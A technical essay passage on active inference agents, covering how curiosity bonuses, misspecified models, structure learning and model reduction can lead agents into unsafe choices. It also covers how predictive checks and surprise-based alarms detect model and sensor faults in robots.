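This does not contradict *Curiosity is Knowledge*, whose guarantee needs a weight above a threshold that depends on the problem and can rise as information becomes scarce. Kandemir and Çelikok show that, unless the starting prior is very optimistic, the weight on novelty must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{K}$ to keep regret near $\sqrt{K}$. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proposes an adjustable weight of roughly this kind, which rises when information is scarce relative to what it takes to get it. The rule also lowers the weight as the agent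 nears the desired certainty, which can happen even when its model is wrong.

Kandemir and Çelikok correct the bonus by taking the square root of novelty and multiplying it by the range of rewards and a logarithmic factor, so that it shrinks at the same rate as the error. If the abstraction is accurate, regret then grows only as the square root of the total number of steps. This guarantee is no better than the one for Bayes-UCBVI when the reward stays fixed. The corrected agent has an advantage when someone chooses its goals in response to its data, because novelty does not depend on the goal.

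The repair makes the agent less safe because it increases the bonus, so the agent retries actions that have gone badly to check whether it was just unlucky. A delivery robot with this repair has more reason to return to the loading bay after an injury there. Lock-out would keep the robot away, which counts as a defect in a theory of lost reward but is safer for the people in the bay.

### Curiosity about the wrong things

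Curiosity can also draw an agent towards facts that are irrelevant to its goals. In one of Kandemir and Çelikok's constructions, the agent already knows which state each observation belongs to, where each action leads and how much reward each state gives. It has only to learn how often each observation occurs within a state, which doesn't help it choose better actions. Yet it prefers the action that brings less reward, because that action produces many different observations and so offers more novelty. With 2,002 detailed states and a reward difference of 0.1, the agent loses at least 50 units of reward over 1,000 episodes if its precision is below 0.9. The guaranteed loss stops growing once the number of episodes exceeds about half the number of states, so the agent could eventually stop losing reward in a long enough run.

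Curiosity about hidden states can be worse, because it need not fade. When observations reveal the state exactly, the information an agent expects to gain about its next state equals its uncertainty about that state, and random transitions can keep that uncertainty high forever. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that cannot stop watching static. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that active inference has the problem even when the agent knows the true probabilities and rewards. By their condition, at a precision of 1, an agent will give up a state with a reward of 1 at every step to wander at random among three states with no reward.

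### What a merged state costs

All the lock-out results assume an exact abstraction, in which grouped states give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. If the abstraction is inexact, the model is misspecified, and Kandemir and Çelikok show that some of the loss is then unavoidable for any agent.

Their example merges two states, A and B, whose best actions differ. At each step the agent is equally likely to be in either. Only the right action can reach a permanent reward, and its chance of doing so is small. An agent that sees only the merged state picks the right action half the time, whatever its exploration rule. In episodes of ten steps, with a 10 percent chance of success for each right action, by their formula the best policy earns 2.87 units of reward per episode and the merged-state agent earns 1.60. More data does not narrow the gap because nothing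 the agent can observe depends on whether it is in A or B.

In the worst case, any agent that acts through an inexact abstraction has regret proportional to the number of episodes, $K$, at a rate set by how much the grouped states differ. A slightly wrong grouping therefore adds only a little regret per episode, but the regret from differences in where the states lead grows with the square of the episode's length.

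An agent could instead choose its abstraction from a list. Standard active inference has an advantage because it judges every candidate by how well it predicts the same actual observations. Kandemir and Çelikok find a worse failure in agents without a decoder, the part of the model that predicts observations. Such an agent judges an abstraction by how well the abstraction predicts its own labels. A coarse abstraction can score very well because it merges the states that are hard to predict, and the data the agent collects while using it cannot show that it is wrong. The agent can therefore keep the coarse abstraction indefinitely, even if the true one is on its list.

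### Whether a model needs to be accurate

Tschantz and colleagues would question whether a model should match the world. No creature can model its whole environment, and they argue that a model made for action can leave out most of it and misrepresent some of what it includes. In their simulations, the agents behaved well partly because their models were inaccurate.

In an exact abstraction, an agent merges states that give the same rewards and lead to the same places. It can merge thousands of such states without making worse decisions. For example, a delivery robot doesn't need to know the colour of the forklifts.

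A robot whose model merges "bay clear" with "forklift reversing" can still count injuries, arrive at an average rate of 5 percent and take the long route. But it will never learn to wait at the bay until the forklift has gone. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the environment does not mark which of its features matter for behaviour. A robot whose model omits the forklifts cannot seek information about them.

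## The case for letting the model grow

The most direct remedy for the missing forklifts is to add them to the model. Engineers cannot list every hazard in advance, so on this view the agent should extend the model itself. It creates a new state when the existing ones fit the data badly, and deletes states that prove useless. This is called structure learning, and Da Costa and colleagues make it the basis of their proposals for aligned AI in *Possible Principles*.

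The agent can use model evidence, the likelihood of the data averaged over the model's parameters, to judge when a table needs another row or column. It cannot judge this by counting.

### With and without an extra cause

For one set of probabilities with Dirichlet counts, the evidence has an exact formula. If $a$ is the list of starting counts and $n$ the list of observed ones, then

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{B(a+n)}{B(a)}, \qquad B(a) = \frac{\prod_i \Gamma(a_i)}{\Gamma\left(\sum_i a_i\right)}$$

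Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a whole number $k$, $\Gamma(k)$ is $(k-1)!$.

In the boiler room example, rain comes through the roof, but the agent attributes the water to the valve. The floor is wet on 10 of 40 days. A model that ignores the weather needs only one estimate of how often the floor is wet. An expanded model adds a state for the weather and keeps separate estimates for days with and without rain. We assume that 20 of the days were rainy, that the agent can tell which, and that every estimate starts with one count for a wet floor and one for a dry floor.

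| Log evidence, in nats | Without weather | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| All ten wet days were rainy | −24.3 | −18.2 |
| Five wet days in each kind of weather | −24.3 | −25.4 |

In the first case, the expanded model's log evidence is 6.1 nats higher than the smaller model's, a ratio of about 430 to 1. In the second, it is 1.1 nats lower, although the expanded model can represent everything the smaller one can. The expanded model spreads its probability over more patterns of data, so it assigns less to the pattern that occurred. Comparing models by their evidence therefore penalizes unnecessary states without any extra rule.

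Model expansion repeats this comparison. The agent proposes an extra state, computes the evidence with and without it, and keeps whichever model has the higher evidence. The formula can only rank models that have been proposed, so if neither the agent nor its designer thinks of the weather, the agent never computes the second column of the table.

### Spare slots

One way round this is for the designer to give the model more states than it seems to need, without defining what the spare ones stand for. Each spare state starts with nearly flat probabilities, so if there are six possible readings, it gives each a probability of about one sixth. If the state the agent currently believes in gives a reading a probability of only 0.01, that reading shifts the odds towards the spare state by a factor of about 17. A few such readings in a row move the agent's belief to the spare state. The counts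 for that state then build up, and from then on it stands for whatever produced the readings.

Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, tested this on a simulated aluminium beam one metre long. The agent slides a one-kilogram mass between ten positions to bend the beam as much as possible. The beam is clamped at its left end, its right end or both, and the clamping changes at random. The agent has only three noisy sensors and does not know how the beam is clamped. In one experiment, it had five context slots for the three clamping arrangements. The slots that explained recurring patterns specialized, and the others stayed nearly blank. Over 100 runs, the agent identified the arrangement and bent the beam about as well as an agent with exactly three slots.

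So a designer needs to know only an upper limit on the number of causes. But the beam had the same three regimes throughout, so the spare slots were never tested on a new one. A new regime might also have been hard to detect. Before the agent starts work, the software sorts sensor patterns from 1,000 random interactions into clusters, one for each slot. It then keeps the clusters fixed, so it would assign readings from a new regime to the most similar existing cluster. Torzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this limits adaptation if conditions change substantially, and suggest re-clustering when free energy passes a threshold.

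The software also grades bending on a six-point scale that stops at the 90th percentile of the early data for each cluster. A beam bending twice as far as it ever had would get the top grade, which the agent prefers. The simulated beam cannot break, but with a real one, the agent could record a beam close to breaking as a success. No number of spare slots would help, because the scale discards the excess before the reading reaches the model.

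### Removing what the data do not need

Growth leaves clutter behind, such as duplicate states and slots that explain one odd event. Bayesian model reduction removes it cheaply. Fitting every simpler model from scratch would be slow, but a simpler model often differs from the full one only in its starting counts. Its evidence then follows from counts the agent already has. Let $a$ be the full model's starting counts, $\hat a$ its counts after the data, and $a_m$ the starting counts of the reduced model. The reduced model would have ended up with $\hat a_m = \hat a + a_m - a$, and its advantage is

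$$\ln P(o \mid a_m) - \ln P(o \mid a) = \ln\frac{B(a)\,B(\hat a_m)}{B(\hat a)\,B(a_m)}$$

If the result is positive, the reduced model predicted the data better.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with one count for a safe trip on the short route and one for an injury. After twenty safe trips its counts are (21, 1), and it predicts an injury on 4.5 percent of trips, close to the true 5 percent. A reduced model in which injuries hardly ever happen has starting counts of (1, 1/32). (Friston and colleagues give 1/32 as an example of the small value that replaces a removed count.) After the same trips its counts are (21, 1/32), and the formula gives it an advantage of 2.9 nats, or about 19 to 1. If the robot adopts this model, its predicted rate of injury falls to 0.15 percent, less than a thirtieth of the true rate. On risk alone, that is enough to make the robot switch from the long route back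 to the short one.

The calculation is correct, since the reduced model did predict those twenty trips better. But a method that deletes whatever was not needed to explain the data will tend to delete rare hazards. A designer can guard against this by requiring a larger advantage before anything is deleted. At the threshold of 16 nats that Friston and colleagues use in the experiment below, the robot would need about 15 million safe trips before it dropped the injury count. Torzoni and colleagues set no such threshold and chose the reduced model with the most evidence. They allowed only positions of the mass to be deleted, and removing four that mattered little hardly changed the agent's behaviour.

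### Choosing among 81 rules

To test curiosity about rival models, Friston and colleagues used a guessing game with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time and has five moves per trial to look around and name a colour. It gets feedback on whether the colour was correct. The centre ball determines the rule. If it is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent already knows how looking works and how the balls behave. It lacks only the table that links the balls and its choice to the feedback.

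Without restrictions, that table could take $2^{432}$ forms, because each of 432 combinations of states could be correct or incorrect. Friston and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that the colour of one ball determines which ball to check, and that the colour of the checked ball is the answer. Any of the three balls can be the one that determines this, and each of its three colours can correspond to any of the three positions. This gives 3 × 3³ = 81 rules, including a few duplicates, and rule 65 is the true one.

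The agent starts by treating all 81 rules as equally likely and averages them into one set of starting counts. After each answer, it updates the counts and uses Bayesian model reduction to score every rule. It commits to the leading rule when the log odds of that rule against all the others together reach 16 nats, or about nine million to one. Until it commits, the agent looks only one move ahead, because the expected information about the rules is hard to compute over a sequence of actions.

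Friston and colleagues ran 64 games. (A caption gives each game 32 trials, but the text mentions discoveries after more than 40 and uses a cut-off of 64.) The agent most often found the rule after about 14 trials, and occasionally after nine. In one game it committed to a wrong rule at the sixth trial, despite the threshold. When the agent sought information about hidden states but not about parameters or rules, it took 28.5 trials on average, compared with 19.4 for the full version. When it sought no information, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games.

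This is good evidence that an agent can quickly pick the right structure from a list that contains it. But the agent explored under unusually forgiving conditions. Its preferences normally give a correct answer 2 nats, a wrong one −6 and no answer 0, but Friston and colleagues switched these preferences off until the agent had chosen a rule. A guess with one chance in three of being right is 3.3 nats worse on average than not answering, while a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about the rule. The agent would therefore have had good reason not to guess if its preferences had been on. Instead, it guessed at nearly every move and was wrong more often than right. A wrong guess in this game only loses points, but a delivery robot that explored in the same way would have no preference against hitting someone until it had worked out the rule.

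### Adding parts during play

The agent in the ball game selects from a fixed list, but *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that adds parts to its model while it plays simple video games. This agent uses four collections of parts in turn. The first groups pixels into objects. The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts which pattern comes next and what reward follows, given the object's position, the action and the nearest other object.

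All four collections grow by the same rule. For each new piece of data $y$, the agent finds the existing component that gives it the highest expected log probability. It compares this figure with a threshold:

$$\tau = \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the probability of the data under an empty component, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the collection grows. If the best component reaches the threshold, the agent assigns the data to it. Otherwise the agent creates a new component around the data, which can happen after a single event.

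For example, one component might cover speeds near 10, with a standard deviation of 1, while an empty component treats all speeds from 0 to 100 as equally likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the threshold is −6.9, and any speed more than about 3.5 away from 10 starts a new component. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 raises that distance to about 5.1. The designer's choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines how strange an event must be before the agent treats it as new. The designer also caps the model at 32 objects, 32 types, 500 patterns of motion and 5,000 interaction components. Every 500 frames, the agent tries merging pairs of interaction components, a form of model reduction that lets it generalize from single events.

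The test covered ten games, with ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. The comparison systems were BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. The scores are total rewards, averaged over the runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
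| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

*AXIOM* reports in its text that the agent matched or beat both rivals in every game, but by these figures it was behind both on Cross and Drive. It was clearly ahead in most other games, with at most 1.6 million parameters against 420 million for DreamerV3. Merging made a large difference in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely and has to apply what it learned in one place to another.

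Cross is the game closest to the loading bay. The player has to cross an eight-lane road and loses a point each time a car hits it. The full agent scored −68 because it expected to learn a lot from collisions and so kept having them. Without the information term, the agent scored −7 because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. Growing the model did not stop the full agent from seeking dangerous experiments, and merging made the problem worse by combining all the uneventful moves into one familiar component, which left the cars as the most informative thing on the screen.

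The researchers also changed the appearance of every object halfway through the runs. When squares became circles and triangles, the agent matched them to the types it knew and carried on. When the colours changed, it often created new types, lost some reward while it relearned how the objects behaved, and then recovered. Telling the agent to ignore colour prevented the loss in some games, but not in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape.

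These tests show that the agent can recover when familiar things look different. They do not include the opposite case, a new danger that looks familiar, where the growth rule would help less. The agent assigns an object with the colour and shape of a known type to that type, and expects it to behave like the others until it does something the existing components explain badly.

### What sets growth off

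In each of these systems, growth starts from an observation. A blank slot fills when the other slots explain some readings poorly, and AXIOM's rule compares the newest data with its existing components. Until an observation arrives that the current model explains poorly, nothing triggers an addition, and the evidence can count against one.

Suppose forklifts work in the loading bay only in the morning, and the robot considers a state for the time of day. It has made ten safe trips in the morning and ten in the afternoon. With one starting count each for safe trips and injuries, the model without the extra state leads by 1.8 nats. If a forklift then injures someone one morning, that model still leads, by 1.1 nats. If injuries kept happening in the morning with no further safe trips, the extra state would pull ahead only at the fourth. (The robot would have switched to the long route well before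 then, simply by counting. The extra state would let it learn that the short route is safe in the afternoon.)

The best case for growth as a safety measure is probably that hazards often have harmless side effects, which the robot can learn from before anyone is hurt. Forklifts, for example, also block the robot's way and delay it. If ten of twenty morning trips ran late and no afternoon trip did, the counts would match those for the boiler room in the rain, and the robot would have 6.1 nats of evidence for a separate morning state before any accident. But the new state would predict delays, because the robot has seen only delays. Someone would still have to tell the robot that a machine that blocks its path can also crush a person.

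### Where the candidates come from

The second condition for growth is a supply of suitable parts. Friston and colleagues call specifying the model space "an outstanding issue". Their method generates candidates automatically by finding states that share the same labels, such as the colours of the balls and the colours the agent can name. They note that this method is not universal. For example, it leaves out rules in which one ball points to a second and the second to a third, and rules that apply only when the agent looks in a certain direction.

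If the truth is one of these, the agent can still become confident. Reaching the 16-nat threshold means only that one candidate is far better than the rest, and it may still be a poor model. Suppose the delivery robot has two candidate models of the short route, one predicting an injury every 100 trips and the other an injury every 1,000. The true rate is one in 20. On average, each trip adds 0.11 nats in favour of the first candidate, so the robot reaches the threshold after about 150 trips. It then commits, at odds of nine million to one, to a rate that is five times too low. Detecting this error requires a different method, which is to test the winning model's predictions against the observed injuries.

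AXIOM has a much larger space of models, but the kinds of parts it can use are also fixed. It describes every object with ten numbers that cover position, velocity, colour, size and time out of sight. For interactions, it considers only the nearest object within a set radius. It can keep adding patterns of motion, but it cannot add an eleventh number to the description of an object. If two objects looked and moved alike but only one was hot, the agent could not represent the difference, and it would average the good and bad results of touching them. This is the merged-state problem from Kandemir and Çelikok, and adding more components of the same kind does not solve it. *AXIOM* lists as its main limitation that the agent's core priors, its built-in assumptions about objects, are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously".

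### The reply from core knowledge

Defenders of growth have a good answer to part of this. No learner, human or artificial, starts from nothing. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke have argued that infants begin with core knowledge, including the expectation that objects persist and move along continuous paths. These assumptions are few and general, and people use them to understand machines that did not exist when the assumptions evolved. A designer who builds in objects, motion and contact does not need to anticipate forklifts. An agent like AXIOM could start to represent a forklift as another moving object, with its own pattern of motion, from the first frame in which it appeared.

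This narrows the problem, because the designer has to anticipate kinds of cause instead of individual causes, and there are far fewer kinds. For a robot in a warehouse, objects and collisions may cover most of what can go wrong, but they would not cover the gas leak in the boiler room, which has no edges, colour or path to follow. The reply holds only to the extent that the built-in kinds match the hazards where the agent works. So far, the evidence for it comes from games whose designers deliberately built them from single-coloured shapes moving along continuous paths.

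A more ambitious reply is to use a class of models expressive enough to include everything relevant. In the ball game, the full set of $2^{432}$ tables contains every possible rule about which combinations are correct. But if all of those tables are equally likely at the start, an agent that has seen 431 of the 432 combinations still has no information about whether the last one is correct. Friston and colleagues' agent could find the rule in about 14 trials because its designers had excluded nearly all the other tables. Such assumptions speed up learning by ruling out possibilities, but one of those possibilities may be true. A designer can reduce this risk by including the complicated models and giving them less weight, though the agent will then learn more slowly when one of them is true.

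The Chinese restaurant process is a standard statistical tool that lets a model add causes nobody listed in advance. Each observation is a customer who either joins an occupied table, which stands for an existing cause, or starts a new table. After $n$ observations, the probability of a new cause is $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero. AXIOM's growth rule is a simplified version of this process, and Torzoni and colleagues relate their spare slots to it.

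In principle, an agent could also use this reserve when it plans. Suppose the delivery robot has made 20 trips on the short route and 100 on the long one, sets $\alpha$ to 2, and assumes that an unknown cause is equally likely to bring success, delay or harm. The chance of an unknown cause is 9 percent on the short route and 2 percent on the long one. The short route's risk rises to 0.077 nats and the long route's to 0.055. If the robot considers only risk, it takes the safer long route, even though it has never seen a forklift or an injury.

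The result is fragile, however. With $\alpha$ at 1, the short route wins again, by 0.037 to 0.049. Even with $\alpha$ at 2, it wins once the robot subtracts novelty, by 0.039 to 0.046. The robot cannot learn from twenty safe trips which value of $\alpha$ is right, so the caution comes from a number the designer chose. The robot also needs "harm" on its list of outcomes before it can give harm a share of the reserve.

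## The case for testing the model against what it predicts

The robot that committed to the better of two bad models could not discover its mistake by comparing them again. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) considers the wider problem of how anyone can know that an agent minimising free energy will succeed in its environment. For agents with poor models, it points to strategies such as model selection and structure learning, but these also compare candidate models with one another.

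The alternative is to test a model on its own. The agent works out what the data should look like if the model is right, and raises an alarm if the real data look different.

### Settling on the nearest wrong answer

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied a Bayesian learner with no true candidate. He showed that, under certain conditions, its beliefs settle within a particular set of candidates as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a modern version, in which beliefs concentrate near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Let $D_\theta$ be the divergence of candidate $\theta$ and $D_{\min}$ the smallest divergence of any candidate. In a formula that Gelman and Shalizi (2010) give in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian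 statistics*, the learner's belief after $n$ observations is roughly

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \approx P(\theta)\, e^{-n\,(D_\theta - D_{\min})}$$

The formula subtracts the best candidate's error, so the learner would end up with the same beliefs if every candidate were one nat further from the truth. Its certainty that one candidate is best therefore gives no information about how close that candidate is to the truth.

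Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a coin. The learner assumes that the coin lands heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time. Suppose the true rate is 60 percent, and 100 tosses give 60 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 percent by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds end at $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one. The learner is then almost certain that the rate is 80 percent, even though a coin with that rate would give 60 heads or fewer in only about one run in 280,000.

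If the coin is fair, the two candidates are equally wrong. Yet after 100 tosses there is a 37 percent chance that the learner's odds favour one of them by at least a million to one, and later tosses can reverse those odds. Berk gave an example in which the learner's beliefs never converge.

The candidate nearest the truth in KL divergence may also be wrong about what matters most. Suppose the delivery robot has two models of the short route, whose true probabilities of goal, delay and harm are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). One model predicts (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), which understates harm fivefold. The other predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), which is right about harm but greatly overstates delay. Their divergences from the truth are 0.05 and 0.15 nats. After about 170 trips, the evidence for the first model over the second would on average reach the 16-nat threshold from the ball game. The robot would then take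 the short route, at a modelled risk of 0.014 nats, although the rejected model would have sent it the long way round.

### When extra candidates make learning worse

Grünwald and van Ommen found that a learner can fail for a long time to find even the best model on its list. Each model in their experiment predicted a number as a weighted sum of some inputs plus random noise, and assumed that the noise had the same spread everywhere. The data broke that assumption. In about half the data points, chosen by fair coin flips, all the inputs and the output were exactly zero. In the rest, the inputs were random and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner could choose how many of 50 inputs to use. A model with four inputs captured the true relationship and predicted about half the data exactly.

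The learner's squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times that of the best model until it had seen 100 data points. It favoured models with too many inputs and was overconfident about its predictions. It recovered with much more data, but took longer still when Grünwald and van Ommen gave it 100 possible inputs. In a comparison experiment where the noise really had the same spread everywhere, the learner performed very well, and extra inputs did not harm it.

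The learner averages the predictions of many models. In this case, the average gave the data high probability although the individual models were poor. Model evidence is the probability that the average gives the data, so a learner can have high evidence, and therefore low free energy, while its predictions are bad by the measure its user cares about.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner respond more slowly to data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

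$$P_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta)\, P(\text{data} \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta$ at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta$ at 0 the learner never updates its beliefs. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and chooses the $\eta$ that best predicts each next point, judged by the predictions of individual models drawn from the learner's beliefs rather than by the models' average prediction. In a variant of the experiment with 100 data points, it chose a rate of about 0.4. In the main experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did when the model was correct, which is reasonable since half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian learning. Choosing the rate by Bayesian methods did not work.

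Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause the same problem. A lower learning rate also cannot add a candidate that the model lacks. In the coin example, a rate of 0.4 reduces the odds in favour of the wrong coin from a trillion to one to about 65,000 to one.

### Checks that need no rival model

A check compares the data with the model's own predictions, so it needs no better model. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed the prior predictive check. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian model already implies a distribution over possible data sets:

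$$P(y) = \int P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,d\theta$$

If the data are extremely unusual under this distribution, something is wrong with the model's starting beliefs or its likelihood.

This test is weak if the starting beliefs are vague. In the boiler room, a model that starts with one count for a wet floor and one for a dry floor treats every possible number of wet days out of 40 as equally likely, so no total could be evidence against it.

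Gelman and Shalizi favour the posterior predictive check, which fits the model first. The analyst simulates new data sets $y^{\text{rep}}$ from the fitted model, chooses a summary $T$, such as the number of wet days, and calculates how often the simulations are more extreme than the real data $y$:

$$p = \Pr\left(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\right)$$

Suppose the floor was wet on ten of 40 days, and all ten came in a row during one spell of rain. A model that treats the days as independent passes a check on the total number of wet days, because it was fitted to match that total. But it would produce a run of ten or more wet days in only about one in 3,700 simulated data sets. Checking for long runs therefore reveals that something persists from day to day, even if nobody has thought of the weather, but someone has to think of checking for them.

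Gelman and Shalizi describe using such checks in a study of American voters. Their first model let each state have its own level of support for the Republicans but gave income the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the data. When they let the effect of income vary by state too, they learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The new model also failed after the 2008 election, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

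A Bayesian might prefer to add one more candidate model, "none of the above". Gelman and Shalizi reply that someone then has to decide how probable the data are if every listed model is wrong, and that this choice can change the conclusions substantially.

Critics of the posterior check object that it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it, and so often misses errors. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge the dispute, but say both sides agree on the main point, that a check can reject a model without an alternative. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, says the analyst already knows the model is wrong, so the aim is to learn how it differs from the data, not to guarantee a fixed rate of error. That aim suits a researcher who has time to study a graph. A robot has to decide within milliseconds whether to keep moving, so its designer needs a threshold and an estimate of how often that threshold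 will give the wrong answer.

### Surprise as an alarm

The obvious quantity for an agent to monitor is surprise, $-\ln P(o)$. An active inference agent already computes variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise, so the alarm costs almost nothing to add. (Free energy can also rise because the agent's inference is poor, which would set off the alarm even if the model were good.)

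High surprise alone does not show that anything is wrong. If a model correctly gives a wet floor a probability of 0.01, one day in a hundred will still be wet and bring high surprise. The useful comparison is with the surprise that the model expects on average, which is the entropy of its prediction:

$$\text{excess surprise} = -\ln P(o) - H(P)$$

If the model is right, the excess of observed over expected surprise averages out to about zero. The learner who is sure that the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time expects 0.50 nats of surprise per toss. With 60 heads and 40 tails in 100 tosses, its surprise averages 0.78 nats per toss, five standard deviations above what it expected.

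Bayesian surprise is a different quantity from surprise. It is the KL divergence between an agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before. When the agent in the boiler room was undecided about the seal, a wet floor had a surprise of 0.60 nats and a Bayesian surprise of 0.22. In expected free energy, novelty is the Bayesian surprise about parameters that an agent expects from a plan. Bayesian surprise makes a poor alarm for a wrong model because it would miss the error when a learner is certain and wrong. Once the coin learner's odds have reached a trillion to one, another tail has a surprise of 1.61 nats but hardly changes the learner's beliefs, so the Bayesian surprise is close to zero.

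As an example of how a threshold works, suppose a camera measures the position of a robot's hand 100 times a second. The noise in each reading is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$ = 0.01 metres. A reading $z$ standard deviations from the prediction has a surprise of $z^2/2$ plus a constant, so a limit on $z$ is a limit on surprise. Now suppose a knock shifts every later reading by 0.04 metres.

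| Alarm if the error exceeds | False alarms per healthy reading | Average time between false alarms | Faulty readings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ (0.02 m) | 4.6% | 0.2 seconds | 2.3% |
| 3σ (0.03 m) | 0.27% | 3.7 seconds | 16% |
| 4σ (0.04 m) | 0.0063% | 2.6 minutes | 50% |
| 5σ (0.05 m) | 0.00006% | 4.8 hours | 84% |

No row looks good, but the fault persists from one reading to the next, while the noise varies. At 5σ, the robot would miss the fault on 20 readings in a row only 3 percent of the time. It could also average four readings, which halves the noise. If the alarm is then set at five times the smaller standard deviation, the false-alarm rate per check stays the same and the chance of missing the fault falls from 84 percent to 0.13 percent. Averaging delays detection by a few hundredths of a second, and it would not help with an event that lasts a single reading.

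Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones. If the camera is knocked once in every 1,000 hours of operation and a false alarm occurs every 4.8 hours, there will be about 200 false alarms for each real fault.

### Robots that check their own sensors

Active inference researchers have built alarms of this kind for robot arms. In *Active Inference for Fault Tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults*, Pezzato, Baioumy and colleagues (2020) simulated a two-joint arm with position and velocity sensors for each joint and a camera that tracks the hand. Active inference already computes the difference between each reading and the model's prediction, which engineers call a residual when they use it to detect faults. Pezzato and colleagues squared each residual, weighted it by the sensor's precision (the inverse of its noise variance), and compared the result with a threshold based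 on noise of up to 5σ. When a sensor crosses the threshold, the controller sets that sensor's precision to zero and relies on the others.

In this first version, the arm's estimate of its own position was biased towards its target. The residual could therefore grow when someone set a more distant target, or when the arm got stuck against an obstacle, even if every sensor was working. Pezzato and colleagues so had to make the threshold vary with the expected discrepancy. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) removes the bias by keeping the goal separate from the estimate, which makes thresholds easier to set. The controller still uses the prediction errors as residuals and sets a faulty sensor's precision to zero.

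*Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) tests a controller that doesn't use a threshold. The controller keeps re-estimating each sensor's precision, so a sensor whose readings differ from the rest gradually loses influence. When a position sensor froze, the mean squared error in the estimated joint position was 0.0036 with no protection, 0.000054 with learned precision and 0.000006 with the threshold method. Learned precision removed most of the error without needing data to set a threshold in advance, but its error was about nine times that of the threshold method.

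A successor learns what normal movement looks like from demonstrations. In *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires*, Mahajan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network on two pick-and-place movements and used the sum of its squared prediction errors as the alarm signal. They set the threshold from 20 normal runs. With false positives at 1 to 5 percent, the network detected 82 to 83 percent of simulated faults, and a simpler statistical baseline detected 74 to 82 percent. The network identified the faulty joint in 79.5 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the baseline. But it still missed more than one fault in six, and after a jammed joint caused a collision, the largest errors appeared in other joints and sensors.

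Some recent evidence also comes from a physical robot. Klintefors, Johansson and Balkenius (2026), in *Temporal signatures of prediction error reveal external forces on an embodied robot*, trained a network to predict the electric current in the two neck motors of a robot's head. They then pushed the head briefly, pressed on it steadily or put an obstacle in its way. A classifier could use the rise and fall of the prediction error to distinguish these contacts from each other and from free movement with high accuracy. It did equally well with the raw current, so the predictions did not improve the classification. The classifier also had to learn from examples of each kind of contact, which a designer would not have for an unforeseen hazard.

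### Alarms in learned world models

Outside active inference, researchers use the same signal in world models, neural networks that learn to predict what an agent will observe next. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) tests it on a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two markers. The world model predicts the next 16 time steps from images. When a sudden force pushed the craft up and to the right, the predictions still showed it descending, an obvious error. The error faded over the next steps because the model was working from newer images, even though the spacecraft was still off course. Eventually the spacecraft drifted so far from anything in the training data that it vanished from the predicted images.

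*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) applies a simple threshold to errors in predicted observations and rewards. These errors stay nearly flat when a fully trained robot works under normal conditions, so a large change stands out. The method assumes that the robot's control policy is unreliable wherever the world model predicts badly, since both learned from the same data. That is plausible, but a policy can also be dangerous where the world model predicts well.

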